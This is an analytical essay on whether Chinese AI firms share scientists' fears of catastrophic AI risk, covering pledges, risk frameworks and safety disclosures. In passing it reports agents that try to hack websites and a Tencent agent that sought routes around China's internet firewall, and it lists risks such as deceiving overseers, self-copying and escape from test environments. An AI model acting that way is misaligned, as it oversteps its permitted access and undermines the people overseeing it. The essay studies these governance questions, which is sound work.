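However, Zhipu's plans give people a smaller role. The next GLM model is to train in environments that the previous one built. Models will generate much of the training data and judge one another's work, and people will make spot checks. Whether that still amounts to human approval depends on who decides which changes are high-risk, and 凤凰网's account of Tang's post leaves that out. Zhipu's spending is better evidence of what it will do than Tang's call for cooperation, which commits the company to nothing until other countries join in. The company has already assigned 60% of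 its new money to self-improvement.

Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, describes Chinese developers, not only Zhipu, as trying to close the gap with Anthropic on self-improving AI. By November Tencent's chief AI scientist, presumably Yao again, was calling the concept "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. The same post describes Chinese AI companies as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take seriously the prospect of AI that matches people (AGI), but not of artificial superintelligence (ASI). Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, recalls that several AI experts long insisted China was not even AGI-pilled.

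Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's Apsara conference in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal, but this does not show how dangerous he thinks it is. Liang, Yao and Lin do not mention catastrophic risk in the talks described above. It would be a mistake to conclude the same of Wu, MiniMax's founder Yan Junjie or the heads of ByteDance without a proper search of their speeches in Chinese.

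### Jobs and the concentration of power

The best-known warning from inside a Chinese AI company is about jobs. On November 7, 2025, DeepSeek sent senior researcher Chen Deli to speak at the government-organised World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. It was the company's first public appearance in almost a year, and RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025) reports that he was pessimistic about AI's future impact on humanity.

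Chen thought AI would be a great help in the short term. He said it would begin to replace some human work in five to ten years and could take over most human work in ten to twenty. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference* quotes him as saying that technology companies would then have to "take on the role of defenders". According to Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss*, he wanted them to tell the public which jobs would go first. Gizmodo's *I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively* reports that he is "extremely positive about the technology" itself.

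Chen's worry differs from the one Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi express, though a foreign reader could easily confuse the two. Everything he predicted could happen with AI that works perfectly and obeys every instruction, and none of it would cross one of the scientists' red lines. His speech still shows that someone at DeepSeek thinks developers are responsible for the consequences of their work and is willing to tell a government audience so.

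Ten months later another DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, published a more personal account of the same fear. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run a model efficiently, and he expected AI to match him at it within six months to a year. In a blog post of September 13, 2026, partly translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he described two possible futures. One was communism, with much higher living standards for everyone, and the other was the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few corporations own nearly everything.

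Liu kept working because he believed that if he held back his company's training, other companies' models would end his career in exactly the same way. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race", he wrote. He trusted neither OpenAI nor Anthropic to share the most advanced AI, and he compared Anthropic's control of it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He had stayed at DeepSeek because it gives its models away.

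Liu believes AI could be as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, but the danger he sees is monopoly, and his remedy is to release powerful models openly and cheaply. The London statement proposes extra checks, and possibly delays, for such releases. A company whose staff thought like Liu would share the scientists' alarm but resist one of their main requests. As of September 18, DeepSeek had neither supported his post nor asked him to take it down.

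### Content rules

Of the three concerns, content rules affect the companies most immediately, because a developer needs permits from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to operate a model in the country. Yet the speakers barely mention these rules. Liu did so only in an aside, when he cut short his description of the communist future for fear that the post would not get past the censors.

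Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes nine days of visits in the spring of 2026 to companies including DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba Cloud. Questions about the regulator were out of place in formal meetings, but late one night somebody mentioned that it was taking a fairly hands-off approach so that the industry could develop. The companies seemed to assume that each should do as much as possible before an official steps in.

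That would help explain why their models differ. In the author's tests, models from Zhipu and Moonshot discussed China's human rights record more readily than those from Alibaba and DeepSeek, perhaps because the start-ups have different cultures and markets. DeepSeek's models had also become noticeably stricter after China's leaders endorsed the company and after government services began to use its models.

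If the companies work on that assumption, they are leaving the state to decide when they have gone too far. That may be reasonable for censorship, where an official can order a company to change an answer. But it is a poor way to handle an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous, because people may have downloaded it thousands of times before the state intervenes.

### What engineers tell visitors

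The same trip produced the most direct evidence that the companies do not share the scientists' views. Technicians at Moonshot called AI safety research "overrated" and saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence, because the company lacked the computing power to build it. One worried more about the job market than about human extinction, and said that AGI would simply mean AI that could do his job as well as he could. Researchers at several other laboratories said they focused on the practical safety problems of today's models. Lingua Sinica therefore questions how far Andrew Yao, or Gao Wen, another senior university computer scientist, represents the businesses that drive the technology.

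The chip shortage that the Moonshot technicians gave as their reason may not last. By September 2026 Zhipu was running its models on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips. Running models for customers is a different task from training new ones, but a company that postpones safety research until it has enough chips may have done none by the time it gets them.

Other engineers were already dealing with something close to loss of control, although they did not call it that. One developer who trained AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) said the main difficulty was stopping the agent from hacking websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework and borrowed from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. When the visiting author tried an agent that Tencent had made available in WeChat, it began looking for ways around China's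 internet firewall to find information, which is a small version of what the scientists warn about in their statements.

The engineers and the scientists may have more in common in practice than their vocabulary suggests, but they disagree about what to do. The engineers fix problems as they appear, under heavy pressure to get agents to market, while the scientists want models tested before release and delayed if they fail.

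The visitors met only a few people at each company, and the hosts wanted to impress them. One person they met told *The Beijing News* that the exchange was a good chance to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. If anything, the hosts' wish to impress makes the remarks at Moonshot more believable, since calling safety research overrated was unlikely to impress a group of Western AI experts.

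Another visitor, a podcaster, came back with a more favourable account. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* disputes the common American claim that China does not care about AI safety, and compares the two countries' safeguards, regulations and research institutions. The accounts do not necessarily conflict, because a country can regulate its chatbots strictly while the engineers who build them give little thought to superintelligence.

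### The February 2026 defence

In February 2026, shortly before a rush of new models for the Lunar New Year, industry insiders responded to foreign criticism by saying that Chinese companies were reducing AI's risks in their own way, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*. They stressed the importance of cultural context and said outsiders should not judge the companies through a Western lens.

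Part of this is fair. A foreign scorecard that counts published safety documents could miss checks a company carries out for its regulator or builds into its chatbot service. People in different countries also disagree on what a chatbot should say about religion, sex or politics, and a Chinese company must follow Chinese law.

The argument is much weaker for catastrophic risk, because instructions for making a pathogen are equally dangerous in any country. The standards are also not purely Western, since more than half of the signatories of the Beijing red lines were from China. If the insiders did mean to reject such standards, they were distancing their companies from Chinese scientists as much as from foreign critics.

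Some engineers don't seem to share the objection. One team borrowed from METR, and a researcher the visitors met judged new models by Western rankings because people did not consider Chinese benchmarks reliable.

### Why so few leaders discuss catastrophe

The simplest explanation is that most founders and engineers are not worried. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that many people in China find warnings of an AI doomsday remote and distinctly Western. In this view, if an AI did go rogue, the authorities could shut it down, cut off the internet and arrest those responsible. A founder with that much faith in the state would have little reason to worry, although an internet blackout in China would not stop a copy of the model running abroad. The remarks at Moonshot and Yang's dismissal of fear fit this explanation.

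Someone who was privately alarmed could also stay silent out of political caution. In September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). A Chinese founder who publicly agreed with Amodei that month would have been contradicting the government.

But caution better explains why founders do not call for a slowdown than why they do not mention the danger. Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, describes AI's effect on society as a topic that Beijing has spent years trying to bury, yet Chen discussed it on a government stage. Loss of control should be a safer topic, since Xi Jinping said in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control, and in November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, carried a warning that AI could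 develop goals of its own and threaten human survival.

The *Qiushi* essay also offers a way to test the explanation. If company leaders had been waiting for permission to talk about loss of control, more of them should do so in the months after the essay. Some might only repeat the official line, so remarks that go beyond it, such as a description of a failure in the company's own model, would be more informative. Tang warned about human oversight two weeks before the essay was published, so he at least was not waiting for it.

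A third possibility is a shortage of safety staff. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) estimates that each of the main Chinese companies has only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. Employees told CMLKevin and Sun that project leaders prefer to put senior researchers on making models more capable, and that slowing the development cycle is widely seen as too costly. They are well placed to know, because many laboratory employees attend their safety courses. But they also hope to place their own auditors inside the companies, which gives them a reason to emphasise the shortage.

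Teams that small would explain why a company publishes little safety research, but not why its founder is silent, since nobody needs a research department to answer a question about whether AI is dangerous. The founder also decides how large the team is. If Zhipu's safety team stays the same size after the company has raised 33.5 billion yuan, a lack of money was not what kept it small.

Finally, the leaders may be preoccupied with keeping their companies in business. Liang told his investors that "at bottom we're still a company" and that the government would not give him a single cent. He said DeepSeek would fix hallucination, in which a model produces false statements, but that it was not a priority. Liu's account of the arms race suggests that competition can keep a person working on something he fears.

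A company's response to rules that would bind all its rivals equally helps distinguish commercial pressure from lack of concern. A founder who is worried but afraid of falling behind should welcome such rules, because nobody would gain an advantage by ignoring the danger, while one who sees no danger would still object to the expense. Tang's call for international cooperation fits the worried founder better, and it would be stronger evidence of concern if he named a specific rule that Zhipu would accept.

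Private remarks would help distinguish lack of concern from political caution, since a founder who is worried but politically cautious should sound more alarmed in private than in public. Conversations with foreign visitors are only partly private. Former employees might be more candid, and they already matter a great deal in the United States. Zhang credits Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 with bringing real fear into mainstream American society. An account from a former employee of DeepSeek or Moonshot, both of which received invitations to address the UN Security Council that month, could reveal more about what those companies believe than another speech by a founder.

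## Ties between the scientists and the companies

Most founders and engineers do not seem to share the scientists' fears. But a company may still act on those fears if a worried scientist taught its staff, advises its regulator or tests its models. The two groups in China are close enough for all of this to happen, because several people have worked on both sides and a few still do. Cases in which a scientist's concern changed what a company did are much harder to find than these ties.

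### People who have worked on both sides

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and a Tsinghua professor, belongs to both groups. Zhipu originated in a transfer of technology from Tsinghua, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which three Zhipu employees helped write. Tang also led the work on Wudao, the Beijing Academy of AI's early language model.

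If the scientists influence any company, it is probably Zhipu. But that influence is hard to detect because Tang is both one of the scientists and a founder of Zhipu. When he tells Zhipu's engineers that people must review every high-risk change, he may be acting on his own opinion, not because anyone outside the company persuaded him.

Zhang Ya-Qin, who spoke at Concordia AI's safety forum, is a former president of Baidu (Concordia AI, 2024). He left in 2019, more than three years before the company released its chatbot, Ernie Bot. He presumably still has friends there, but nobody from Baidu joined him in signing any of the first four dialogue statements.

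Zhou Bowen spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States and then led AI at JD.com, a Chinese e-commerce company. Zhang Hongjiang, who signed the first dialogue statement, previously ran the software company Kingsoft. Neither JD.com nor Kingsoft is among China's nine leading developers. Apart from Tang, these people moved from business into research institutes, and none had helped build the models the scientists now worry about.

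### Teaching and hiring

Andrew Yao's closest link to the industry is through teaching. His institute at Tsinghua houses the Yao Class, an undergraduate programme that Singer and colleagues describe as a feeder for some of China's leading AI start-ups. Yao Shunyu, who leads Tencent's AI research, graduated from the programme in 2019. Yin Qi, another graduate, became chairman of StepFun in January 2026. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin also studied at Tsinghua, where Tang Jie taught him.

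The Beijing Academy of AI has a similar reputation. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* mentions its nickname, the "Whampoa Academy of AI", after the military academy that trained many of Republican China's commanders and whose graduates ended up on both sides of a civil war.

Students do not necessarily adopt their teachers' fears. Yao Shunyu graduated four years before Andrew Yao helped convene the first dialogue on AI safety, and neither Yao Shunyu nor Yang sounded worried at the AGI-Next conference. If a former student credited a professor with a particular test or a delayed release, that would be better evidence that teaching had changed a company's conduct.

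Hiring could matter more in future. If each company has only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction, as CMLKevin and Sun estimate, two or three recruits from Zhou's or Zeng Yi's laboratory would make up a large part of the team. They would still need a manager willing to hold back a model on their advice.

### Advice to the government

The scientists have better access to officials than to the companies' engineers. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, an advisory body chaired by Xue Lan published ethical norms for AI, which included keeping it under human control at all times.

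Some of this advice reaches China's top leaders. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 most senior officials. Xi Jinping used the session to call for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). Three months later Zheng warned a Shanghai audience that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). He may have told the Politburo the same thing, but the public record of the session does not show whether he did.

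In July 2026, again in Shanghai, Xi himself spoke of loss of control. DigiChina, in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, calls this his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically, but doubts that he meant what foreign safety researchers mean by it. Some of those researchers were still impressed. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that one joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

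If the scientists helped bring about that speech, it may be their greatest success so far. Singer and colleagues had suggested a year earlier that Yao, Xue and their allies might be influencing Xi's thinking. But a speech changes how a company tests its models only if officials turn it into a rule or the company chooses to act on it. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues saw no binding safety requirements for frontier models. A year later Alvin Wang Graylin reported that regulators were still mainly concerned with information security and political content.

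Graylin also found that the laboratories generally treated safety as compliance and gave little priority to loss of control. He had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so he is unlikely to have overlooked signs that developers shared his concern. Several people told him that American limits on chips made matters worse, because a laboratory short of computing power will cut corners on testing. That may be true, but the argument also suits companies that want more chips.

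A scientist's advice is likely to matter most to companies with this attitude once it becomes a rule, because the state can force them to comply. Until then, they can applaud Xi's speech without changing their tests.

### Technical standards

Standards are one way for scientists' advice to become a rule. In Venice in September 2024, Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Hongjiang and foreign colleagues asked governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. Three months later, in December, Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, released a draft guide to emergencies involving generative AI. It issued the final version in September 2025. In the guide, the committee sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and asks providers to prepare for them, watch for early signs, respond quickly and review their response afterwards.

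Zhang and colleagues describe this sequence but do not claim that the scientists caused it, and they have good reason to be cautious. Three months is a short time to draft such a guide, so the committee may have started before the Venice meeting. China's Emergency Response Law had also already divided the response to disasters and epidemics into the same four phases, so a committee with no interest in runaway AI could have copied the scheme from there.

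Zhou Bowen, one of the scientists, has chaired TC260's new working group on AI safety since March 2026. Concordia AI thinks the group could speed up national standards. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework already mentions weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but compliance is voluntary. A standard requiring developers to test for those dangers before release would be much stronger evidence of Zhou's influence.

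### The Shanghai framework

Zhou has also tried to give developers a method they could adopt without waiting for regulation. In July 2024 he proposed that they set two limits for dangerous capabilities: a red line, which marks an outcome nobody should accept, and a yellow line, which gives early warning before the red line is reached. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) presents the yellow line as a complement to the safety policies of Western developers such as Anthropic. A model below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while one that crossed it would need much stricter checks.

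In July 2025, Zhou's Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which turned the idea into a procedure for developers of general-purpose models. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and large-scale manipulation. It also covers AI that conducts research without supervision, deceives its overseers, copies itself or colludes with other systems. Much of this list matches the red lines that scientists signed in Beijing in 2024.

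For example, one red line is a model that lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. Developers check how close a model is to that line by running it on question sets such as WMDP-Bio, which measures hazardous knowledge. They are supposed to forecast a model's abilities before training it, test it before release and keep monitoring it afterwards. The results place the model in one of three zones. The last column of the table below comes from the companion framework for open-weight models that Concordia AI and Zhipu published in November 2026.

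| Zone | What the developer does with any frontier model | What it does with an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Releases it with standard safeguards | Publishes the weights in full, with documentation |
| Yellow | Adds stronger safeguards and obtains special authorisation | Releases it in stages or only to approved users |
| Red | Restricts its development and use | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

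The laboratory tried the procedure on 18 Chinese and foreign models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) placed none of them in the red zone. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or unsupervised AI research, but most crossed it for persuasion and manipulation. Zhou co-wrote the updated report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

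Companies were slower to use the framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies that had published policies of this general kind by December 2025, none of them Chinese. Of the nine, Zhipu seems to have come closest to adopting the Shanghai framework, by taking part in the companion framework eleven months later. The companion applies the Shanghai framework's red and yellow lines to models that anyone can download.

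It also addresses a serious gap in the original. Many of the safeguards meant for the yellow zone, such as checking users' identities and filtering their requests, work only while the model runs on the developer's servers. Once the weights are public, anyone with modest skills can remove a model's refusals with a little extra training and share the altered copy. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do, and to set lower danger thresholds for it than for a closed model. They also recommend filtering hazardous material out of the training data, because nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned.

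These recommendations are close to what Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had asked for in London that April. They are somewhat at odds with Tang's July memo, which put participation ahead of technological barriers. Zhipu's name is on the companion framework, so the company has endorsed a text under which developers should sometimes withhold their model weights. This endorsement is the best evidence so far that an idea from the scientists has reached one of the companies.

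Still, Zhipu does not promise in the document to apply the framework to its own models. The document presents it as a foundation for others to build on. It leaves the thresholds for open-weight models to a "holistic judgment" that weighs a model's abilities, its likely users and where they will run it against society's capacity to cope with the harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country with strong cyber defences and unacceptable in one without them. This approach is sensible, but it would make it hard for an outsider to show that a company had exceeded a threshold.

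The companion document leaves loss of control off its list of risks, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The red lines it borrows still cover loss of control, but the document, which a company helped write, gives little attention to the danger that most alarms Yao and Zeng Yi.

The companion framework cites Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 as an example of good practice. The release came three months before that document, so the document did not prompt it. The Shanghai framework could have prompted it, but Zhipu might equally have been imitating American companies or responding to the government.

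### Evaluation

Evaluators can influence a company if they see its model before release, or if a bad result would embarrass it. Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills to evaluate models. It trains its own large models and runs OpenCompass, a testing platform with hundreds of benchmarks. But Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it could legally demand early access to a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek. Those companies also have a reason to refuse, because the laboratory's models compete with theirs.

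Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing has produced its own benchmark for frontier risks, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). All the institutions listed on the paper are research bodies, most of them connected with Zeng or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Researchers can run such a test on an open-weight model without asking the developer. This makes the test independent, but the developer is also free to ignore the results, and the weights are already public by then.

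Government-backed testers may have more influence. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state think tank where Wei Kai works, evaluated nine models from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two of the 15 as high risk and nine as medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that most of the published results are anonymous. Customers could not tell from them who had made the two high-risk models, so the developers had little reason to be embarrassed. The academy may have told the developers privately, and they may have fixed the faults.

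There seems to be no public case of one of these tests leading a company to delay or change a model, though Concordia AI's paid test of a DeepSeek model may be a step toward that. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observes that in both China and the United States, the people who know most about testing models often lack the authority to require it.

### The comparison with Pugwash

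Scientists without a mandate have influenced a powerful state before. In 1957, a group of such scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Canada, to discuss nuclear weapons, and the meetings continued for decades. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that such contacts helped change Soviet policy on nuclear tests and missile defence.

Many of the Soviet participants were insiders. Igor Tamm had led a group of theorists who worked on the first Soviet hydrogen bomb. Lev Artsimovich had worked on separating uranium isotopes for the atomic project. Evgeny Velikhov, who became prominent in the 1980s, helped run the Kurchatov Institute, the centre of Soviet nuclear research, and advised Mikhail Gorbachev.

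Their ideas sometimes reached national leaders. In 1962 Pugwash scientists proposed placing sealed, automatic seismic stations on each side's territory to detect secret nuclear tests, and that December Nikita Khrushchev took up the proposal in a letter to President Kennedy. The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, which avoided the problem of detecting them. But in 1986 Velikhov helped American scientists set up seismic equipment near the main Soviet test site.

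Agreement on missile defence took longer. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, American scientists argued that missile defences would only encourage the other side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected that argument in 1967, but in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting such defences. Evangelista gives the scientists part of the credit.

Emanuel Adler's 1992 article, *The Emergence of Cooperation*, focuses on the American experts who developed the theory of arms control. Adler argues that their ideas succeeded because officials adopted them and some of the experts entered government, and that the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. Jerome Wiesner, for instance, attended the Pugwash conference in Moscow in late 1960 and became Kennedy's science adviser in early 1961.

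The comparison with Soviet scientists is strongest on access to the state. Evangelista found that the centralised Soviet system gave outsiders few ways to influence policy, but that a leader they persuaded could change it quickly. China looks similar, and Zheng Nanning's briefing to the Politburo is the kind of access that Soviet scientists hoped for. Tamm and Artsimovich were also worth listening to without a mandate, because both knew the weapons programme from the inside.

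Only a few of the Chinese signatories, such as Tang Jie and Zhang Peng, know a leading company's plans well. Zhou Bowen knows how to build a large model but not what Moonshot intends to do with its next one, and Fu Ying and Xue Lan are even further removed from the companies. Americans who talked to Artsimovich were talking to someone who had helped build the bomb, whereas Xue advises the government that regulates the AI companies.

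Ownership of the technology also differs. The Soviet state owned all its warheads, so Gorbachev was able to stop nuclear tests in 1985, whereas China's models belong to competing companies, most of them private. DeepSeek may be moving closer to the Soviet pattern, since Graylin reports that it is now partly state-owned. There is also less time. Eight years passed between the meeting in India and the missile treaty, while Chinese companies release new models every few months.

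Even good inside connections did not guarantee restraint. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the convention that bans biological weapons, and soon it secretly expanded its programme to make them. Yuri Ovchinnikov, one of the programme's chief promoters, was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which also organised Soviet participation in Pugwash.

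## What the companies have promised and disclosed

Even if the scientists have no influence over the companies, their statements could help predict what the companies will do. Since 2023 the scientists have asked developers to test for catastrophic risks, keep their models within safe limits and give the authorities evidence that the models are within those limits. If these statements do predict what the companies do, the companies should have made much the same promises and should by now be keeping them.

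The companies made their pledges in their own names, so the pledges clearly represent them. The remaining questions are how much the companies promised and whether they kept those promises.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, Britain and South Korea persuaded 16 AI developers to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the only Chinese model developer among them. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing two months earlier.

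Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the companies promised to assess a model's risks at every stage of its life, set thresholds for unacceptable risk and explain how they would keep their models below them. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. According to Longterm Wiki, signatories had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish a safety framework for severe risks.

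Of the pledges made by Chinese companies, the one made in Seoul comes closest to what the scientists want. But it lets developers choose their own thresholds and judge their own models, whereas the scientists who met in Venice and London wanted governments involved in both.

The other eight companies did not sign in Seoul, and ignorance of the pledge does not fully explain why. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit. Their absence is therefore better evidence of reluctance than their absence from the 2023 extinction statement, which some of them may never have seen. But it does not show that they objected to the pledge's contents. A company might have been unwilling to make promises to the British government, or might have been waiting to find out what Beijing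 wanted.

MiniMax joined in February 2025, a few days before the summit in France. MLex (2025) reported that 01.AI, a Chinese start-up outside the nine, joined at the same time, along with Nvidia and Magic AI. That made 20 signatories, including two of the nine companies, Zhipu and MiniMax.

### The industry alliance's pledge

Far more Chinese companies made promises at home. In December 2024, 17 of them signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included seven of the nine: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, Zhipu and ByteDance, which signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Moonshot and StepFun were not among the first signatories. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) called the pledge the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken.

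Signatories make six commitments. They promise to put a named leader and a specialist team in charge of safety, and to have experts attack each model before its release to find weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming. They promise to protect their training data and the data they collect from users, and to test their infrastructure for security holes. They also promise to tell the public about their models' limitations and risks, and to research the safety of new applications such as AI agents.

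Singer found the wording so similar to the Seoul commitments, and in places identical, that the drafters probably copied them. But they left out the red lines. None of the six commitments obliges a company to hold back a model, whatever the test results. Singer suggests that the government wanted to show it welcomed AI, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage, and that red lines would have looked too restrictive.

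The promise to test also addresses different dangers. For large models, signatories give priority to reliability in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A model could be reliable in all five fields and still explain how to make a pathogen.

| What the scientists ask for | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Industry alliance's commitments (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for catastrophic risks before release | Risk assessment at every stage of a model's life | Red-teaming before release, with priority for fields such as healthcare and finance |
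| Red lines or danger thresholds | Each company sets its own | No red lines, only "realistic" baselines that each company sets |
| Holding back a model that fails | Yes, if the company cannot reduce the risk enough | No |
| Evidence that others can check | A published safety framework | Public information about safety measures, limitations and risks |
| About 30% of research budgets for safety | Continued investment in evaluation, no figure | A specialist team, no figure |
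| Extra care with open weights | Nothing specific | "Appropriate" safety measures |

CSET cited public commitments to test models as an example of tying hands. A promise ties a company's hands only if someone can tell when the company has broken it and can penalize the company for doing so. Nobody outside Tencent can tell whether its risk baselines are "realistic", and the alliance has no binding way to enforce any of the six commitments.

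The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state think tank that works with the alliance, followed up by asking signatories to report by March 15, 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies. Concordia AI took this as a sign that CAICT was serious about implementation, but the request was meant to collect good practice, and a company with little to report faced no obvious penalty.

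Signing was also easy. The industry ministry guides the alliance, so a large developer may have found refusing more awkward than agreeing. A company that did not intend to test for catastrophic risks could have signed as easily as one that had already started testing.

Singer gives a better reason to take the pledge seriously, which is that the alliance's work has foreshadowed regulation before. In 2019 and 2020, its working groups made recommendations and drew up a self-discipline pledge, and regulators later built on both when writing rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happens again, companies will follow their 2024 commitments because the state will require it.

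In October 2026, the Russian news site SecurityLab reported that China's rules mostly covered applications, content and the behaviour of agents, and did not require developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published that September, lists recursive self-improvement, deception of evaluators and escape from isolated test environments among the risks, but still sets no binding thresholds for the most powerful models.

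### The July 2025 version

In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several research institutions launched an expanded pledge, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, public education and training in AI skills.

The drafters also rewrote the sixth commitment, on research. In the 2024 version, companies promised to assess "uncontrollable elements" in agents and in AI that operates physical machines, which was the closest they came to mentioning loss of control. The 2025 version omits the phrase and instead commits companies to assessing and preventing the misuse of AI in high-risk settings.

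The pledge moved closer to the scientists' position on misuse but further from it on loss of control, in the same month that scientists in Shanghai signed their statement on deceptive AI. The drafters may not have intended the change on loss of control. CAICT presented the new material as an addition on frontier risks, and someone may have cut the old phrase just to make room.

AI Frontiers describes the launch as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. A decision by DeepSeek to withdraw its promise after seven months would be important evidence about its intentions, but it is not clear that companies signed anything in July. The published text attributes the pledge to the association's members and names no company. DeepSeek also reportedly disclosed that month how it had carried out the original commitments, which would be odd if it were backing out of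 them.

Concordia AI reports that 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments on AI agent safety in early February 2026, again under the alliance's leadership, but does not name them. In the first quarter of that year, CAICT tested agents that run on users' own devices and found that they rarely produced harmful content, but that many still struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

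### Whether individual signatures predict company pledges

Of the nine companies, only Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun had employees who signed any of the first four dialogue statements. If those signatures reflected company policy, these three companies should have made the most promises.

Zhipu and MiniMax signed both the Seoul commitments and the Chinese alliance's weaker pledge, although nobody who worked at MiniMax had signed any of the scientists' statements. ByteDance signed only the alliance's pledge, and StepFun signed neither.

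With only nine companies, almost any pattern could be due to chance. Still, using the scientists' lists to predict which companies would make promises would have given the right answer for Zhipu and the wrong one for MiniMax.

### The count of 857 releases

The best evidence of what the companies disclose is a review published in October 2026 by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. It covered 857 models that the nine companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The researchers looked for published safety results that they could match to a particular version of a model. The results could concern harmful answers, resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that a company takes safety seriously did not count.

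China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis found a safety test result for the specific model in 31 of 857 releases. Only nine releases, or 1.1%, had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases, almost 95%. The developers of the remaining 13 had presumably written something about safety without giving a result for that particular model.

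These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a release. By this count, the nine companies released an average of 95 models each in under six years. No company trains that many separate frontier models, so the total almost certainly includes many variants, such as smaller sizes, versions adapted for programming and minor updates. If a developer releases a model in ten sizes and publishes tests only for the largest, the count includes one release with a result and nine without, even though users may learn a good deal about all ten from those tests.

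If nine-tenths of the 857 were minor variants that needed no tests of their own, and all 31 results belonged to the remaining 86 or so models, the share with a published result would rise from 3.6% to about 36%. These assumptions are deliberately generous, but they show that the headline figure could badly understate how often companies publish results for their main models. The share with a result at launch would still rise only to about 10%.

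The starting date also lowers the figures, because SemiAnalysis included models released before the scientists' first statement and before any of the companies' pledges. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, provide a check on this because Chinese companies had released few of them before the end of 2024. According to SecurityLab, 93% of Chinese companies' reasoning models had no published result, which is barely better than the figure for all models. Older releases therefore do not fully explain the low publication rate, and there is little sign that the December 2024 pledge led companies to publish more.

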